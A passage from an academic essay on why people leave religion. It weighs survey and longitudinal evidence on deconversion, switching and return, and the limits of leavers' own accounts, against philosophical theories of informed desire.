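Most of these studies miss the people who drift away, who have little reason to join a forum for former believers or volunteer for an interview about their loss of faith. For example, LeCount (2017), in *Leaving Religion: A Qualitative Analysis of Religious Exiting*, collected 610 complete survey responses, 531 of them through Reddit. Former Jehovah's Witnesses made up 14% of her sample, though Witnesses are less than 1% of the American population. Her respondents mostly said they had been influenced by logic, religious rules, specific events and education. A sample like this probably exaggerates the share of leavers who reasoned their way out.

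### Four types of story from Bielefeld

The largest set of interviews is the one from Bielefeld. Streib's team gave questionnaires to 129 people who had left a religious group, and 100 of them agreed to talk. The interviewer began by noting that the person had recently left a particular organization and asking what had happened in their life before and after. This lets people start wherever they like, including with something no researcher would have put on a list. From the answers, the team constructed four types:

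- *Pursuit of autonomy.* A person who grew up in a religion and took it for granted comes to find it confining and gradually steps out of it, usually in adolescence or early adulthood.
- *Debarred from paradise.* A person joins a demanding group, often hoping that it will heal an early trauma or protect against loss, and leaves it disappointed, sometimes after decades. Streib considers this the most intense and dramatic type, and says that these people almost never join another religious organization.
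- *Finding a new frame of reference.* A person finds the mainstream church of their childhood too loose, and moves to a stricter group that offers more structure and intensity.
- *Lifelong quests and late revisions.* A seeker tries one group after another and leaves each when it does not meet their needs.

The four types differ in what the person wanted from religion, such as freedom, healing or structure, and whether they got it. Doubt and criticism appear in these stories, but none of the types is defined by a fact the person discovered or an argument they could not answer. People who find a new frame of reference, like the Methodist who joined a stricter congregation, even end up believing more firmly than before.

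### Triggers, reasons and causes

When people explain why they left, they may be naming the trigger, the reason or the cause, which can all be different. The trigger is the event that started the process, the reason is the consideration they think justified leaving, and the cause is what actually made the difference.

Daniel, an invented Baptist deacon, tells an interviewer that he left because the Gospels contradict one another about Easter morning. He had read about the contradictions at twenty-two and hadn't worried about them. At forty-one, he learned that the elders of his church had known for years that a youth leader was abusing a girl, and had told her parents to keep quiet. He stopped teaching Sunday school that month and spent the winter reading biblical scholarship. By the time he resigned in the spring, he no longer believed the Gospels were reliable.

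The news about the elders was the trigger, and Daniel's reason was the contradictions in the Gospels. He may be right about the contradictions, and they may be a good reason to leave, whatever led him to take them seriously. Whether the scandal or the contradictions caused him to leave depends on what he would have done without each of them. If the elders had behaved well, he would probably have gone on living with the contradictions as he had for nineteen years. If the Gospels had agreed, he might have moved to another Baptist church in anger. In that case, both the scandal and the contradictions caused him to lose his faith. But perhaps he was finished with Christianity by the end of that first month and would have found another argument if this one had failed. The contradictions would then be his reason for leaving but not a cause of it, and Daniel himself may not know which account is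 true.

Pew's twelve items mix triggers with reasons. Marrying someone of another religion is most naturally a trigger, while unhappiness about the treatment of women is a reason. Drifting away describes how a person left but gives no reason. Losing belief in the teachings is part of what most people mean by deconversion, so a person who cites it still hasn't explained what made the teachings hard to believe.

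Real cases are just as hard to sort. The Bielefeld team used a former Mormon, Gina, as a leading example of the pursuit of autonomy. The anthropologist Peter Stromberg, in the handbook edited by Enstedt and colleagues, points out that her story centres on a man she loved, who lost his faith. She could not bear to stay apart from him, and eventually she left the church too. Stromberg thinks one could just as accurately say she left to preserve a relationship, which is nearly the opposite of seeking independence. In the table of contents that the bookseller Schweitzer Online gives for the team's 2009 book, a case heading quotes another interviewee, Timothy, as saying that he took a long time after leaving to stop believing in God. Atheism therefore wasn't his reason for leaving, though an interviewer who met him later and asked only about his present views could easily have assumed that it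 was.

### How far to trust these accounts

Memory is one source of error. Hayward and colleagues found that adults revise their childhood religious identity to match their present one. The same applies to their reasons for leaving, probably more strongly, because a reason leaves less of a trace than a baptism or a weekly habit. A convinced atheist will recall early doubts more easily than early fervour. The Bielefeld surveys contain a hint of how such revision could work. In Chen and Streib's later analysis, a high "need for cognition", which is roughly an enjoyment of hard thinking, was an outcome of deconversion, and Streib's team does not list it among the traits that predict deconversion. If leaving made some people fonder of argument, they may now remember having always been that way and explain their exit accordingly.

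People also learn from one another how to tell such a story. Evangelical churches have a tradition of testimony, in which a convert describes being lost and then found. Starr, Kauffman and Waldo (2019), in *Digital Irreligion*, studied an online forum where former Christians post accounts of leaving and call them "extimonies." On a Reddit forum for former Mormons, people who lose their faith often say that their "shelf" broke, meaning an imagined shelf where they stored troubling questions until the weight was too much. Lesley Wright (2021), in *The Broken Shelves*, frames her study of accounts from that forum around this image. Chalfant, in *Thank God I'm an Atheist*, looked at two websites, one of them a page for "converts" on Richard Dawkins's site, and found that recurring metaphors presented atheism as something the writer had discovered. Telling the story this way makes the outcome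 seem like a matter of finding the truth, and leaves little room for the influence of friends, moods or luck.

A newcomer who reads fifty stories about broken shelves before writing their own will tend to notice the parts of their life that fit. Stromberg goes further, arguing that researchers have no access to a deconversion apart from what the person says about it, and that the conventions of the story partly make up the change itself. This seems too strong for some purposes, since the date of a resignation letter or the answers to an earlier survey don't depend on how anyone later tells the story. But he is right that a researcher who reduces a long interview to a few codes will miss much of how the person connected events. Bielefeld University described the four types, in its announcement of a follow-up book, as capturing how people's searches "were narrated," which fairly describes what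 the interviews can establish.

Surveys with fixed answers avoid some of these problems but create others. When Pew asked people why they have no religion, the most popular answer was that they can be moral without it. That answer was not on the list of reasons for leaving, so we don't know how leavers would have rated it. Results also depend on which ratings the researcher counts as important. Among leavers who now have no religion, 51% called loss of belief extremely or very important and another 22% called it somewhat important, so "half" and "nearly three quarters" are both defensible summaries.

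Other pollsters get quite different numbers. WGCU News (2024) reported a survey by PRRI, a research institute, in which 67% of people who had left a faith tradition said they simply stopped believing in its teachings and 47% (about 60% of those under thirty) cited negative teaching about the treatment of LGBTQ people. PRRI's *Unveiling the Exodus* describes an earlier survey in which the corresponding figures were 56% and 30%, and 29% said their family was never that religious, an answer Pew did not offer to leavers. Some of this variation comes from who answered, since the earlier PRRI survey included people who had moved to a different denomination. The order of the reasons is more trustworthy than the percentages. Loss of belief comes first in both PRRI surveys and in Pew's, but each survey used different wording for the LGBTQ issue or social teachings, and the share who chose that reason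 ranged from 30% to 47%.

LeCount could check the problem directly, because she chose her 17 interviewees from among her survey respondents. Two of them had written in the survey that they left mainly because they lost their faith. In the interviews, none of the 17 gave that as the main reason without adding something more specific. The survey answers may not have been false, since people tend to summarize on a survey and describe the events behind the summary when an interviewer asks for more.

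### Late reasons can still be real ones

Leavers may still be right about why they left. Suppose a woman who left the church at nineteen first says at fifty that she left because of how it treated her brother. She may have lacked the words or the courage to say so at nineteen, and reading other people's stories could have helped her recognize what had been bothering her. A standard story may also become standard because it fits many people. If many Mormons put off hard questions for years and then stop believing all at once, the broken shelf is a good description, even though they learned it from a forum.

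In the surveys that Chen and Streib analysed, people who later reported leaving a religious group had already shown less confidence in the truth of its texts and teachings, and had rated themselves as less religious. So when leavers say that they stopped believing, this is unlikely to be only a later invention. The same surveys found that these people had less positive relationships with others before they left, which hardly anyone gives as a reason. Without the person noticing, weak ties may have made leaving easier or encouraged the doubts in the first place. Leavers may therefore describe their doubts accurately without knowing what caused them.

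People's accounts of why they left are reasonably good evidence that they had doubts or grievances, especially where several kinds of study agree. They are much weaker evidence about which of these came first, and weaker still about what would have happened without it.

### What the accounts reveal about responsiveness

None of Pew's twelve reasons mentions an argument, a book or a discovery. People who stopped believing after reading a historian, after a child's death or after two years among friends who find religion silly would all give the same answer. Pew's 46% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of leavers who were moved by facts or arguments in the way responsiveness assumes.

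The 46% is too narrow in another respect, because theories of informed desire count every relevant fact, including facts about people. A Catholic who leaves on learning that her bishop protected an abuser has responded to a fact that bears directly on whether to trust the bishop and fund his diocese, but much less on whether God exists. Whether she counts as responsive to the evidence depends on which attitude changed. The fact is a good reason to stop giving money, but if she became an atheist the same week, something besides the evidence probably contributed.

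About a quarter of leavers who now have no religion said that losing belief in the teachings was of little or no importance. Their answers are consistent with responsiveness, which allows that other things move people too, but they show that a change of religious identity alone is poor evidence that a person has learned anything. A philosopher citing leavers as people who became better informed would have to exclude this group.

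The accounts do fit a more limited version of the assumption, that arguments mainly affect people who are already dissatisfied. The writers Wright and colleagues studied seldom said that an unbeliever had talked them out of their faith, and they described taking doubts they already had to other Christians. Perez and Vallières found that inquiry and discontent were intertwined. On this view, Daniel's nineteen years of indifference to the Gospel contradictions would be typical. The view would count against expecting an argument to carry the same weight whatever the listener's mood, but these studies can only suggest it, because they include no one who met the arguments while content and then reported what happened.

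They also leave out everyone who met the same arguments and stayed. Suppose a thousand believers read a book on contradictions in the Gospels, and fifty lose their faith because of it. If a researcher interviews only those fifty, all of them will truthfully say that the book changed their minds, but the researcher will hear nothing from the 950 who read it and still go to church. Pew did survey people who had kept their childhood religion, and 64% said that believing its teachings was an important reason, but the survey doesn't show how many had ever faced a serious case against those teachings. To measure responsiveness to an argument, researchers need to start with people who are about to meet it and afterwards count both those who leave and those who stay.

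## How long leaving takes and how often people return

Most Americans who change religion do it young. In the 2025 survey by Alper and colleagues, 85% of those who had switched said they had done so by age 30, and 46% had switched as children or teenagers. People who end up with no religion tend to switch earliest. Of those who grew up in a religion and now have none, 53% said they left before turning 18 and another 36% before turning 30. Among people who moved to a different religion, or took one up after a childhood without any, about three in ten had switched before 18.

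Any sample that includes young adults will exaggerate how early people switch, which explains some of this pattern. A 24-year-old who has switched, for example, must have done it before 30. But most Americans aged 65 and over who have switched also say they did it before 30, even though they have had decades to switch later. Errors of memory are harder to correct for, because a man who stopped believing at 25 but hated Sunday school at 12 may now give the earlier age.

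More than half of these people left before they were old enough to vote. A sixteen-year-old who gives up Catholicism has usually read little theology or history, and she may know few adults outside her parents' circle. Whatever she has learned since, she is a poor stand-in for the well-informed person philosophers have in mind. The same is true of people who stay, most of whom acquired their religion even younger and may never have made a decision about it.

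The age at which someone left is also a poor guide to how long leaving took. Daniel, the Baptist deacon, would probably tell a pollster that he left at 41, though he first read about the contradictions in the Gospels at 22.

### Following the same people for years

Three research teams have followed the same people over time and looked at what happened around the time some of them left their religion. In the largest study, *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2023) used eleven yearly waves of a nationally representative survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults. During those years, 450 of them left Christianity and 181 joined it. The study dates changes in institutional affiliation, which may not be when someone's faith ended.

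The Dutch deconverts' religious beliefs and practices declined before, during and after their exit. A woman who stops calling herself a Catholic in 2015, for example, has probably been praying and believing less for some time, and both will probably decline further. If this pattern is typical, there is often no single identifiable point when a person changes their mind. Theories of informed desire, by contrast, tend to describe someone who learns a fact and then wants something different.

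As the converts approached conversion, they attended services and prayed more, but their belief in God did not rise. Perhaps many had already believed in God, which would leave little room for a rise. If not, they took up the practices of a religion before its central belief, and it would be hard to say that an argument had persuaded them.

Chen and Streib covered a longer period of people's lives, pooling two decades of data from Germany and the United States on 4,451 people. Of these, 502 had measurements about eight years before and after the reported change. They compared people who had left the religion they grew up in with people who had stayed, and examined many possible predictors and outcomes instead of testing one hypothesis. Such a broad search can produce associations by chance, so the results that recur in other studies deserve the most weight.

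A long decline is one pattern that recurs. The people who left scored lower than the others on every dimension of religiosity before, during and after deconversion. Signs of lingering religiosity also seemed to give way later to indifference. But the measurements were too far apart to show whether someone lost their faith over six months or ten years.

Future leavers were more open and less extraverted than those who stayed, and had poorer relations with other people. They remained less extraverted after leaving. Streib and Chen (2024), in *Predicting deconversion*, had already found a similar pattern and more early signs across three samples. People who later left scored lower on agreeableness, self-acceptance, purpose in life and the sense of being able to manage their surroundings.

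In the original Bielefeld study, German deconverts showed signs of a mild crisis, with lower emotional stability and self-acceptance than members of the groups they had left. Bielefeld University's *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion* now suggests that their low well-being may have existed long before they left, so leaving may not have caused it.

The remaining study followed Chinese Protestants, most of them students, over three years. Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, reports that Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues gave them the same questionnaires six times. Over 600 people completed them all, and 188 of those people stopped describing themselves as Christian at some point. That is a very high rate for three years, though less surprising in a group this young. Just over 82% of the 188 became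 non-believers, a few became Catholics, Buddhists or Taoists, and the rest chose "other".

Hui's team matched the leavers by age, gender and student status with people who had stayed, and found no clear difference in how the two groups' personalities changed. Both groups became somewhat less extraverted and less agreeable. If the team had followed only the leavers, they might have attributed both changes to the loss of faith.

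The groups already differed at the start, when everyone was still a Christian. Those who would later leave were less emotionally stable and less trusting. They cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more about self-direction, pleasure and power. At least some of the difference between the groups therefore existed before anyone left, and it may have contributed to their leaving. A researcher who studied the two groups only at the end could easily have concluded that losing their faith had turned people against tradition.

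### Openness and well-being

The table sets out what the three studies found on the two traits where they are hardest to reconcile.

| Study | Who and how long | Openness to experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleidorn and colleagues | Dutch adults, eleven yearly waves | Leavers fell slightly at the time of leaving | No change in leavers |
| Chen and Streib | Germans and Americans, about eight years before and after | Leavers were higher beforehand | Leavers had worse relations with others beforehand |
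| Hui and colleagues | Chinese Protestants, six times in three years | No clear difference in change between leavers and stayers | Better for about half of leavers, worse for about half |

The Bielefeld and Dutch results on openness seem to conflict, but both can be correct, because Chen and Streib's finding concerns people's starting level, while Bleidorn and colleagues measured how much people changed. For example, if future leavers began half a standard deviation above everyone else and dropped by a tenth of a standard deviation when they left, they would still be the more open group. These numbers are invented, but Bleidorn and colleagues do describe the psychological changes as generally small.

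The conflict is sharper over whether leaving a religion makes people more open, as many former believers would say it did for them. The Dutch leavers became slightly less open, the leavers in Hui's study changed no more than the people who stayed, and Chen and Streib do not list openness among the outcomes of leaving. The gap of 1.3 standard deviations in openness between American deconverts and members probably reflects who leaves, and perhaps who agrees to take part in such a study, more than any effect of leaving. It is unclear why openness would fall at all. Religion gives people music, ritual and large questions to think about, and people who give these up may rate themselves as a little less interested in such things.

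The Dutch and Chinese results on well-being are more compatible than they first appear, because the average will hardly change if half of leavers feel better and half feel worse. In Hui's data, people who were extraverted and coping well before they left tended to be stronger afterward, while those who were anxious or in poor health were more likely to become more distressed. As a group, leavers also reported a greater improvement in sleep than those who stayed. Before telling Hannah whether to give up her church, Railton's informed adviser would have to know whether she was likely to feel better or worse afterward.

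### People who join, return or change again

Some people also move toward religion. In Pew's large 2023–24 survey, 26% of Americans who grew up without a religion now have one, while 23% of those who grew up in a religion now have none (top row of the next table). Far more people made the second move, mainly because so few Americans grew up without a religion. The 23% comes from dividing the 20% of adults who left religion for none by the 86% who grew up in one. The other figures come from Alper and colleagues.

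| | Grew up in a religion, now have none (%) | Grew up with none, now have a religion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 23 | 26 |
| Aged 65 and over | 13 | 46 |
| Under 30 | 35 | 20 |

Older Americans raised without religion were much less likely to stay nonreligious than those raised in a religion were to stay religious. Among adults under 30, those raised without religion are more likely to stay as they were raised. Older people have had more time to change, which may partly explain why fewer of those raised without religion stayed nonreligious. But it can't explain why older people raised in a religion have left it the least. So which upbringing is more likely to last seems to depend on when people were born. Perhaps young Americans have better information than their grandparents had at the same age, but they also grew up around many more people who had no religion.

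Older surveys are consistent with this. *Secular and Liminal* (Lim, MacGregor and Putnam, 2010) cites figures from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. In the mid-1970s, two thirds of respondents raised without religion belonged to a religious group as adults. Some thirty years later, the share was still above 40%.

None of these figures measures how many people return. Pew compares the religion someone grew up in with the one they have now, so it counts a Catholic who became an atheist at 18 and returned to Mass at 35 the same way as someone who never left. To detect such returns, researchers have to interview the same people more than once.

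Lim and his colleagues surveyed 3,108 American adults in 2006 and reached about 62% of them again a year later. Of those who had said in 2006 that their religion was "nothing in particular," more than 30% named a religion in 2007. By comparison, 92% of Catholics and 86% of Protestants gave the same answer both times. Yet the share with no religion barely changed, from 15.4% to 14.9%, because about as many people who had named a religion in 2006 had stopped naming one.

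Lim and colleagues found that most of these people reported no significant change in belief or practice, so it would be a mistake to count them as converts and deconverts. A woman who grew up Lutheran, vaguely believes in God and goes to church at Christmas might call herself a Lutheran to one interviewer and "nothing in particular" to the next. Lim and colleagues call such people "liminal", meaning halfway in and halfway out of a religious identity, and think some may be content to stay that way for life. They compare them to political independents who usually lean toward one party. The wording of the question can affect how such people answer. Gallup, which did not suggest "no religion" as a possible answer, found fewer people with no religion than other pollsters did.

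Over longer periods, more of the change in religious identity is probably real. An article from the John Templeton Foundation describes a study in which the psychologists Neal Krause and Gail Ironson asked people whether they were religious, spiritual, both or neither. A quarter changed their answer over seven years, and older people were less likely to do so.

The same article describes Gudrun and Werner, a German couple from the Bielefeld interviews. They were Jehovah's Witnesses in 1975, when the end of human history that the Witnesses had predicted for that year did not come. They left after discussing their growing doubts. When their daughter was born, they joined the regional Protestant church. Then the pastor moved away, and they found a charismatic congregation, where Gudrun felt at home and Werner was enthusiastic until he grew bored. The researchers first met them in that congregation,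 and by the time of the second interview, about ten years later, the couple had left it too.

Gudrun and Werner changed churches more than once, but a pollster who asked only about their childhood religion and their present one would record a single change, or none. Their reasons for moving were mixed. One was a failed prophecy, which was a good reason to doubt the people who made it. The birth of a daughter and the departure of a pastor each led them to a new church too, though neither event is evidence about God.

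### Where leavers end up

In the Bielefeld team's original study, 66% of the American deconverts and 59% of the German ones joined no new religious organization after leaving. The next table shows how Bielefeld University divides this group.

| What they did after leaving organized religion | United States (%) | Germany (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lived without religion | 36 | 59 |
| Kept a private religious practice | 40 | 38 |
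| Took an interest in new forms of religion without joining | 24 | 3 |

Multiplying these figures shows that only about a quarter of the American deconverts and a third of the German ones ended up without religion in any form. The project began with people who had left fundamentalist groups and new religious movements, so the sample does not represent leavers in general. But the top row of the table is close to what Streib found in the 2008 survey.

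Many of the rest had changed what they call themselves. About 64% of American deconverts described themselves as more spiritual than religious, compared with 37% of the members who stayed. In Germany the figures were 37% and 18%. Most of the American deconverts in this study had therefore not become atheists, and some still pray every day.

How long people stay where they end up after leaving is much less certain. The team interviewed 277 people in the original study, both deconverts and members. They managed to re-interview 53 people ten years later and 39 three years after that. People who keep changing churches, towns and partners are probably the hardest to find again, so the interviews may make people's lives look more settled than they were.

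### The levelling-off in the United States

Religious decline in the United States has paused, though one might expect a country with many leavers to keep growing less religious if leaving were a one-way movement toward better information. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025) dates the start of this stable period to about 2020. Mbah's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* reports from Pew's October 2026 study that 70% of adults identify with a religion, compared with 71% in 2020, and that the share attending services at least monthly went from 33% to 34%. Christian Today's *New study casts doubt on talk of religious revival in US* reports that PRRI's 2025 survey of about 40,000 adults also found little change in affiliation over a year.

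Talk of a revival rests mainly on the youngest adults. Of Americans born between 2004 and 2008, 41% say they attend services at least monthly, a higher share than among people born in any decade from the 1960s to the 1990s. Men in this group attend more than women, by 47% to 35%, a reversal Pew had not seen before in its surveys. But only 34% of the group pray daily, compared with 47% of all adults. Diamant (2026), in *Mixed signals on religion for young adults in U.S.*, reports that people just a few years older, born from 2000 to 2003, are the least religious age group in how often they pray, how important religion is to them and how many identify with one. Some of the youngest may still be going to church with their parents. Pew's researchers say it is too early to know whether the figures show a lasting change or a temporary one.

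The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The decline of Christianity has slowed* explains that a lasting halt to the decline would require either young adults to become more religious as they age or a new generation to be more religious than its parents. Cooperman found no clear evidence that young adults are becoming more religious with age. The youngest adults might be more religious than their parents, but so far the evidence is limited to how often they attend services.

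The levelling-off is weak evidence that individuals have settled, because the national share without a religion can stay flat while many people join and leave the group in similar numbers. In Lim and colleagues' survey, that share was almost the same in both years, although nearly a third of the people in the group had changed their answer.

### The withdrawn British revival

The evidence for a religious revival in Britain has been largely discredited. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on surveys by the polling company YouGov. It reported that church attendance rose by 56% between 2018 and 2024, and that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds in church rose from 4% to 16%, according to Emma Fowle in *Premier Christianity*. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* (2026) records that the Bible Society withdrew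 the report on 26 March 2026, after YouGov admitted that the sample was faulty. Some respondents had apparently given fraudulent answers.

The surveys used an opt-in panel, whose members sign themselves up, often for money. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* warns that such panels can give misleading results, especially for young people. In an earlier American test, 12% of young opt-in respondents claimed to be licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine. People who click "yes" to finish quickly will also be counted as churchgoers.

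Surveys that choose people at random show no Christian revival in Britain. In the government's Labour Force Survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who call themselves Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 4% of adults under 35 attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, about the same as before the pandemic. Among people aged 70 and over, the share fell from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025. A vicar who thinks the congregation is getting younger may be right, but the most likely reason is that older people have stopped coming.

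The Bible Society still says its main message was right, and now argues that young people who call themselves Christian practise their faith more than older ones do. NatCen found some support for this. Since the pandemic, under-35s who identify as Christian have been about six percentage points more likely than those over 55 to attend church monthly. But the gap was seven points before the pandemic, so it isn't evidence of a change. Only a quarter of under-35s call themselves Christian, compared with about half of those over 55. The young people who still do may be more committed, since fewer of them keep the label out of habit.

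Claims of growth have continued. In September 2026, Evangelicals Now's *Nearly a third of UK evangelicals are new, survey finds* reported on a survey organized by Ligonier Ministries UK, an evangelical body, which found that nearly a third of British evangelicals began attending Sunday services in the past year or two. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't establish growth, because a church that gains thirty newcomers and loses thirty old members is no bigger than before. YouGov planned to repeat the original survey later in 2026 with tighter controls against fraud, which should be a better test.

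### Settled views and unchallenged ones

Most theories of idealized values require reflection to end in settled views. Few people switch religious identity after 30, and older people are less likely to give up the one they have. This stability doesn't show that their views are settled, if "settled" means that they would survive further facts and arguments, because a view can last forty years without being tested.

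Two sisters might leave the Methodist church at 19 and still have no religion at 60. Ruth marries a minister's son, argues with him about God for thirty years, reads the books he gives her and sits with her parents while they pray at the end of their lives, and she still doesn't believe. Karen moves to a city where none of her friends goes to church and hardly thinks about religion again. They would give the same answers in a survey, but only Ruth's forty years are much evidence of a settled view. Karen might return for good within a year if she were widowed and a kind neighbour took her to church.

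The same distinction applies to believers. Hannah has been an Adventist all her life, and nearly all her friends are Adventists, so her constancy is more like Karen's than Ruth's. This may also be part of why switching slows after 30. By that age people have often chosen a spouse, a town and a circle of friends, and are less likely to meet someone whose opinion they care about who disagrees with them about religion. Or perhaps by 30 they have heard the main arguments and made up their minds. The age at which people switch is consistent with either explanation.

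Change can mislead, as constancy can. A reversal counts against stability only if it comes from further thought about the same question. Someone who says "Lutheran" one year and "nothing in particular" the next, with the same beliefs throughout, hasn't changed their mind on reflection. When Gudrun and Werner joined a church because they had a baby, their circumstances had changed, and a theory like Railton's allows a person's good to change with their circumstances.

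Werner's later history comes closer to that. In the charismatic church he began to examine his beliefs in light of science and to compare the Bible with Assyrian and Egyptian writings, and he came to believe in a benevolent God who is no longer almighty. He had thought about these questions on and off since he was a young man among the Witnesses. At 79 he was still restless, while Gudrun, at 83, was more content with her faith than when she was younger.

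## Family, community and change between generations

Few people examine their religion for as long as Werner did. The home a person grew up in predicts fairly well whether they have kept their childhood religion, even if we know nothing about what they have read. Alper and colleagues scored childhood homes from 0 to 8 on four questions: how often the person went to services, how often their parents talked about religion, how many practices such as grace before meals they kept up, and how religious they would call the household. The share who have kept their childhood religion falls from 82% among people from the most religious homes to 77%, 62% and then 47% among those from the least religious.

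The gap between people who remember their childhood religion fondly and people who don't is wider still (84% against 24%), but some leavers may have come to remember it more harshly. Alper and colleagues report that, among people who grew up Protestant, 72% of those who are still Protestant recall a mostly positive experience, compared with 29% of those who now have no religion. The gap in going to services at least monthly as a child is much smaller, 83% to 66%. This smaller gap is more reliable because people are less likely to misremember whether they went to church regularly than how they felt about it. Two thirds of these former Protestants therefore had an ordinary churchgoing childhood.

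*The Tides of Religion* (Cranney, Dyer and colleagues, 2024), a review from an institute at Brigham Young University, a Latter-day Saint institution, reports that children leave more often when they get on badly with their family or when their parents are harsh or permissive. It also cites a study of twins that found a large genetic component in who leaves and who stays. A devout mother may therefore have devout children partly because they share her temperament, and researchers who ask only about her churchgoing will attribute the whole resemblance to it.

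### Learning from what people do

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation of why parents' practice might matter more than their teaching. People learn most of what they know from others and can seldom check it. Lying is easy, so a learner who believed everything would often be deceived. Learners can guard against this by watching whether speakers act on their words, especially in ways that would be against the interests of anyone who didn't believe them. A man who praises solar power may only want to sell panels, but if he has paid for panels on his own roof, he presumably thinks they work. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays.

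Religious claims are unusually hard to check, so displays of belief should matter more for them than for claims about solar power. A small girl hears about both God and dragons. One difference is that the adults she trusts get up early on Sundays, fast and give away money for God, but do nothing like that for dragons. She comes to believe in God. If she does the same things when she grows up, her own children will have the same reason to believe. But if she keeps the belief and drops the practice, they will hear about God without seeing her act on her belief, and fewer of them will be convinced. Belief could fade this way over two generations without anyone being argued out of it.

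### Testing the theory

Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester turned Henrich's idea into a questionnaire about how much the adults who raised a person had acted on their religion, for example by attending services or making sacrifices for it. *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals* (Turpin, Andersen and Lanman, 2018) reports that the answers predicted whether Americans believed in God and how certain they were, even after Lanman and Buhrmester adjusted for general religious upbringing. One of the two told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the link is probabilistic, since some people see many such displays and reject God while others see very few and believe.

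In *The Origins of Religious Disbelief*, Gervais, Najle and Caluori tested this theory against its rivals in a representative sample of 1,417 American adults. Some sociologists expect people to lose interest in religion once they feel safe and can rely on hospitals and pensions. Some psychologists think belief in gods comes naturally, so disbelief requires either effortful thinking or some difficulty in imagining other minds. The researchers measured all of these factors. For effortful thinking, they used a nine-question reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong but a moment's thought can correct it.

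Having seen few displays of faith was the strongest of these predictors of disbelief, with a coefficient of 0.28, followed by reflective thinking at 0.13 and difficulty imagining other minds at 0.05. Feeling secure had almost no correlation with disbelief, but a comparison within one rich country is a poor test of a theory about why rich countries differ from poor ones. People who had seen the fewest displays had about 90% higher odds of being atheists than people with the highest reflection scores. For example, if the most reflective people had a 20% chance of being atheists, those who had seen the fewest displays would have about a 32% chance.

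Reflective thinking predicted disbelief only among people who had seen relatively few displays of religious commitment. This casts some doubt on the assumption that the outcome of reflection is independent of upbringing, because it suggests that equally thoughtful people from devout and less devout homes will tend to end up with different beliefs. But the test measures a general habit of thought, and many of these people may never have applied it to religion.

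In *Corrected by collegial commentators*, a reply to critics of his book on atheism, Gervais (2025) accepts that reasoning leads some people to atheism and denies only that it explains most atheism worldwide. He also warns that a factor that goes along with disbelief need not explain it, just as ibuprofen cures headaches but a lack of ibuprofen doesn't cause them. This caution applies to displays too, since the evidence for them rests mostly on adults' memories of their parents, and unbelievers may remember less devotion than there was. In the 2021 data, disbelief also correlated more strongly with liberal views on social issues (0.48) than with having seen few displays (0.38). Gervais and colleagues treated politics as a variable to adjust for, since none of the theories they were comparing was about politics.

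### Good and bad priests in Ireland

An experiment can avoid the problem of memory. Turpin, Andersen and Lanman recruited 185 Irish Catholics, telling them the study was about how emotion affects recall of news stories. Each participant read two unrelated stories and then one of three others, chosen at random: one about a priest who had died for others, one about an unrepentant priest who had sexually abused children while the Church protected him, and one about cookery. The participants then sorted words such as "angel" and "heaven" under "real" or "imaginary" as fast as they could, and filled in three questionnaires about their faith.

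Neither priest made a detectable difference on any measure. Participants' memories of their own parents did predict their answers to all three questionnaires, though not how they sorted the words. Turpin and colleagues suggest that displays may shape belief during childhood, after which one more example changes little. They also point out that the participants were over thirty and still called themselves Catholic after more than two decades of abuse revelations, so anyone whom such a story could drive away had probably already left. One article is also very little exposure compared with a whole childhood, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether seeing displays throughout childhood causes belief.

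In *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, Turpin and Willard surveyed 247 Irish adults baptized as Catholics, including people who had left Catholicism. They sorted participants by whether they still called themselves Catholic and whether they accepted the Church's teachings.

| | Catholics who accept the teachings | Catholics who reject the teachings | Former Catholics |
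|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 97 | 60 | 90 |
| Parents' displays, from 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Average guess at the share of priests who have abused children (%) | 20 | 36 | 40 |
| Believe in God (%) | 99 | 100 | 23 |

Both groups that had rejected the Church's teachings thought much worse of its priests. But everyone who rejected the teachings and still called themselves Catholic believed in God. Once Turpin and Willard took group and parents' displays of faith into account, a person's guess about priests did not predict how strongly they believed. The former Catholics differed in that their parents had done less to show their faith. Nearly all the participants had gone to Catholic schools, so most had received plenty of religious teaching, which evidently was not enough on its own.

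This is one survey taken at one time, and people may have come to think worse of priests after leaving. Still, the scandals seem on the whole to have weakened their trust in the Church but not their belief in God. If Daniel, the Baptist deacon whose elders hid a youth leader's abuse, resembled these Catholics, the scandal by itself would have made him lose trust in the elders but would not have changed his belief in God.

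### The cost of leaving

Many people stay in a religion partly for reasons that would remain if they stopped believing. Among Americans who have kept their childhood religion, 44% told Pew that the sense of community was an extremely or very important reason for staying, and 39% said the same of familiarity. Among lifelong Jews, the most common such reasons were traditions (60%) and community (57%).

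Leaving a strict group can also mean losing family, friends and work. Jehovah's Witnesses are expected to avoid most contact with anyone the congregation has formally expelled. A 45-year-old man who grew up as a Witness may have a Witness wife and parents, a job with a Witness firm, and few friends outside the group. If he becomes convinced that the teachings are false, he can say so and lose most of this, or he can keep going to meetings. If he stays and still tells pollsters he is a Witness, a survey of affiliation would count him as a believer, even though his beliefs had changed in response to the evidence.

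The prospect of heavy losses also affects what people are willing to find out. A man who would lose his family if he stopped believing has a good reason not to read a book that might change his mind. Brandt excluded reward and punishment from his procedure for testing desires, but nobody can remove them from this man's life. In Chen and Streib's surveys, people who later left their religion had poorer relations with others. This may be partly because people with poorer relations have less to lose by leaving.

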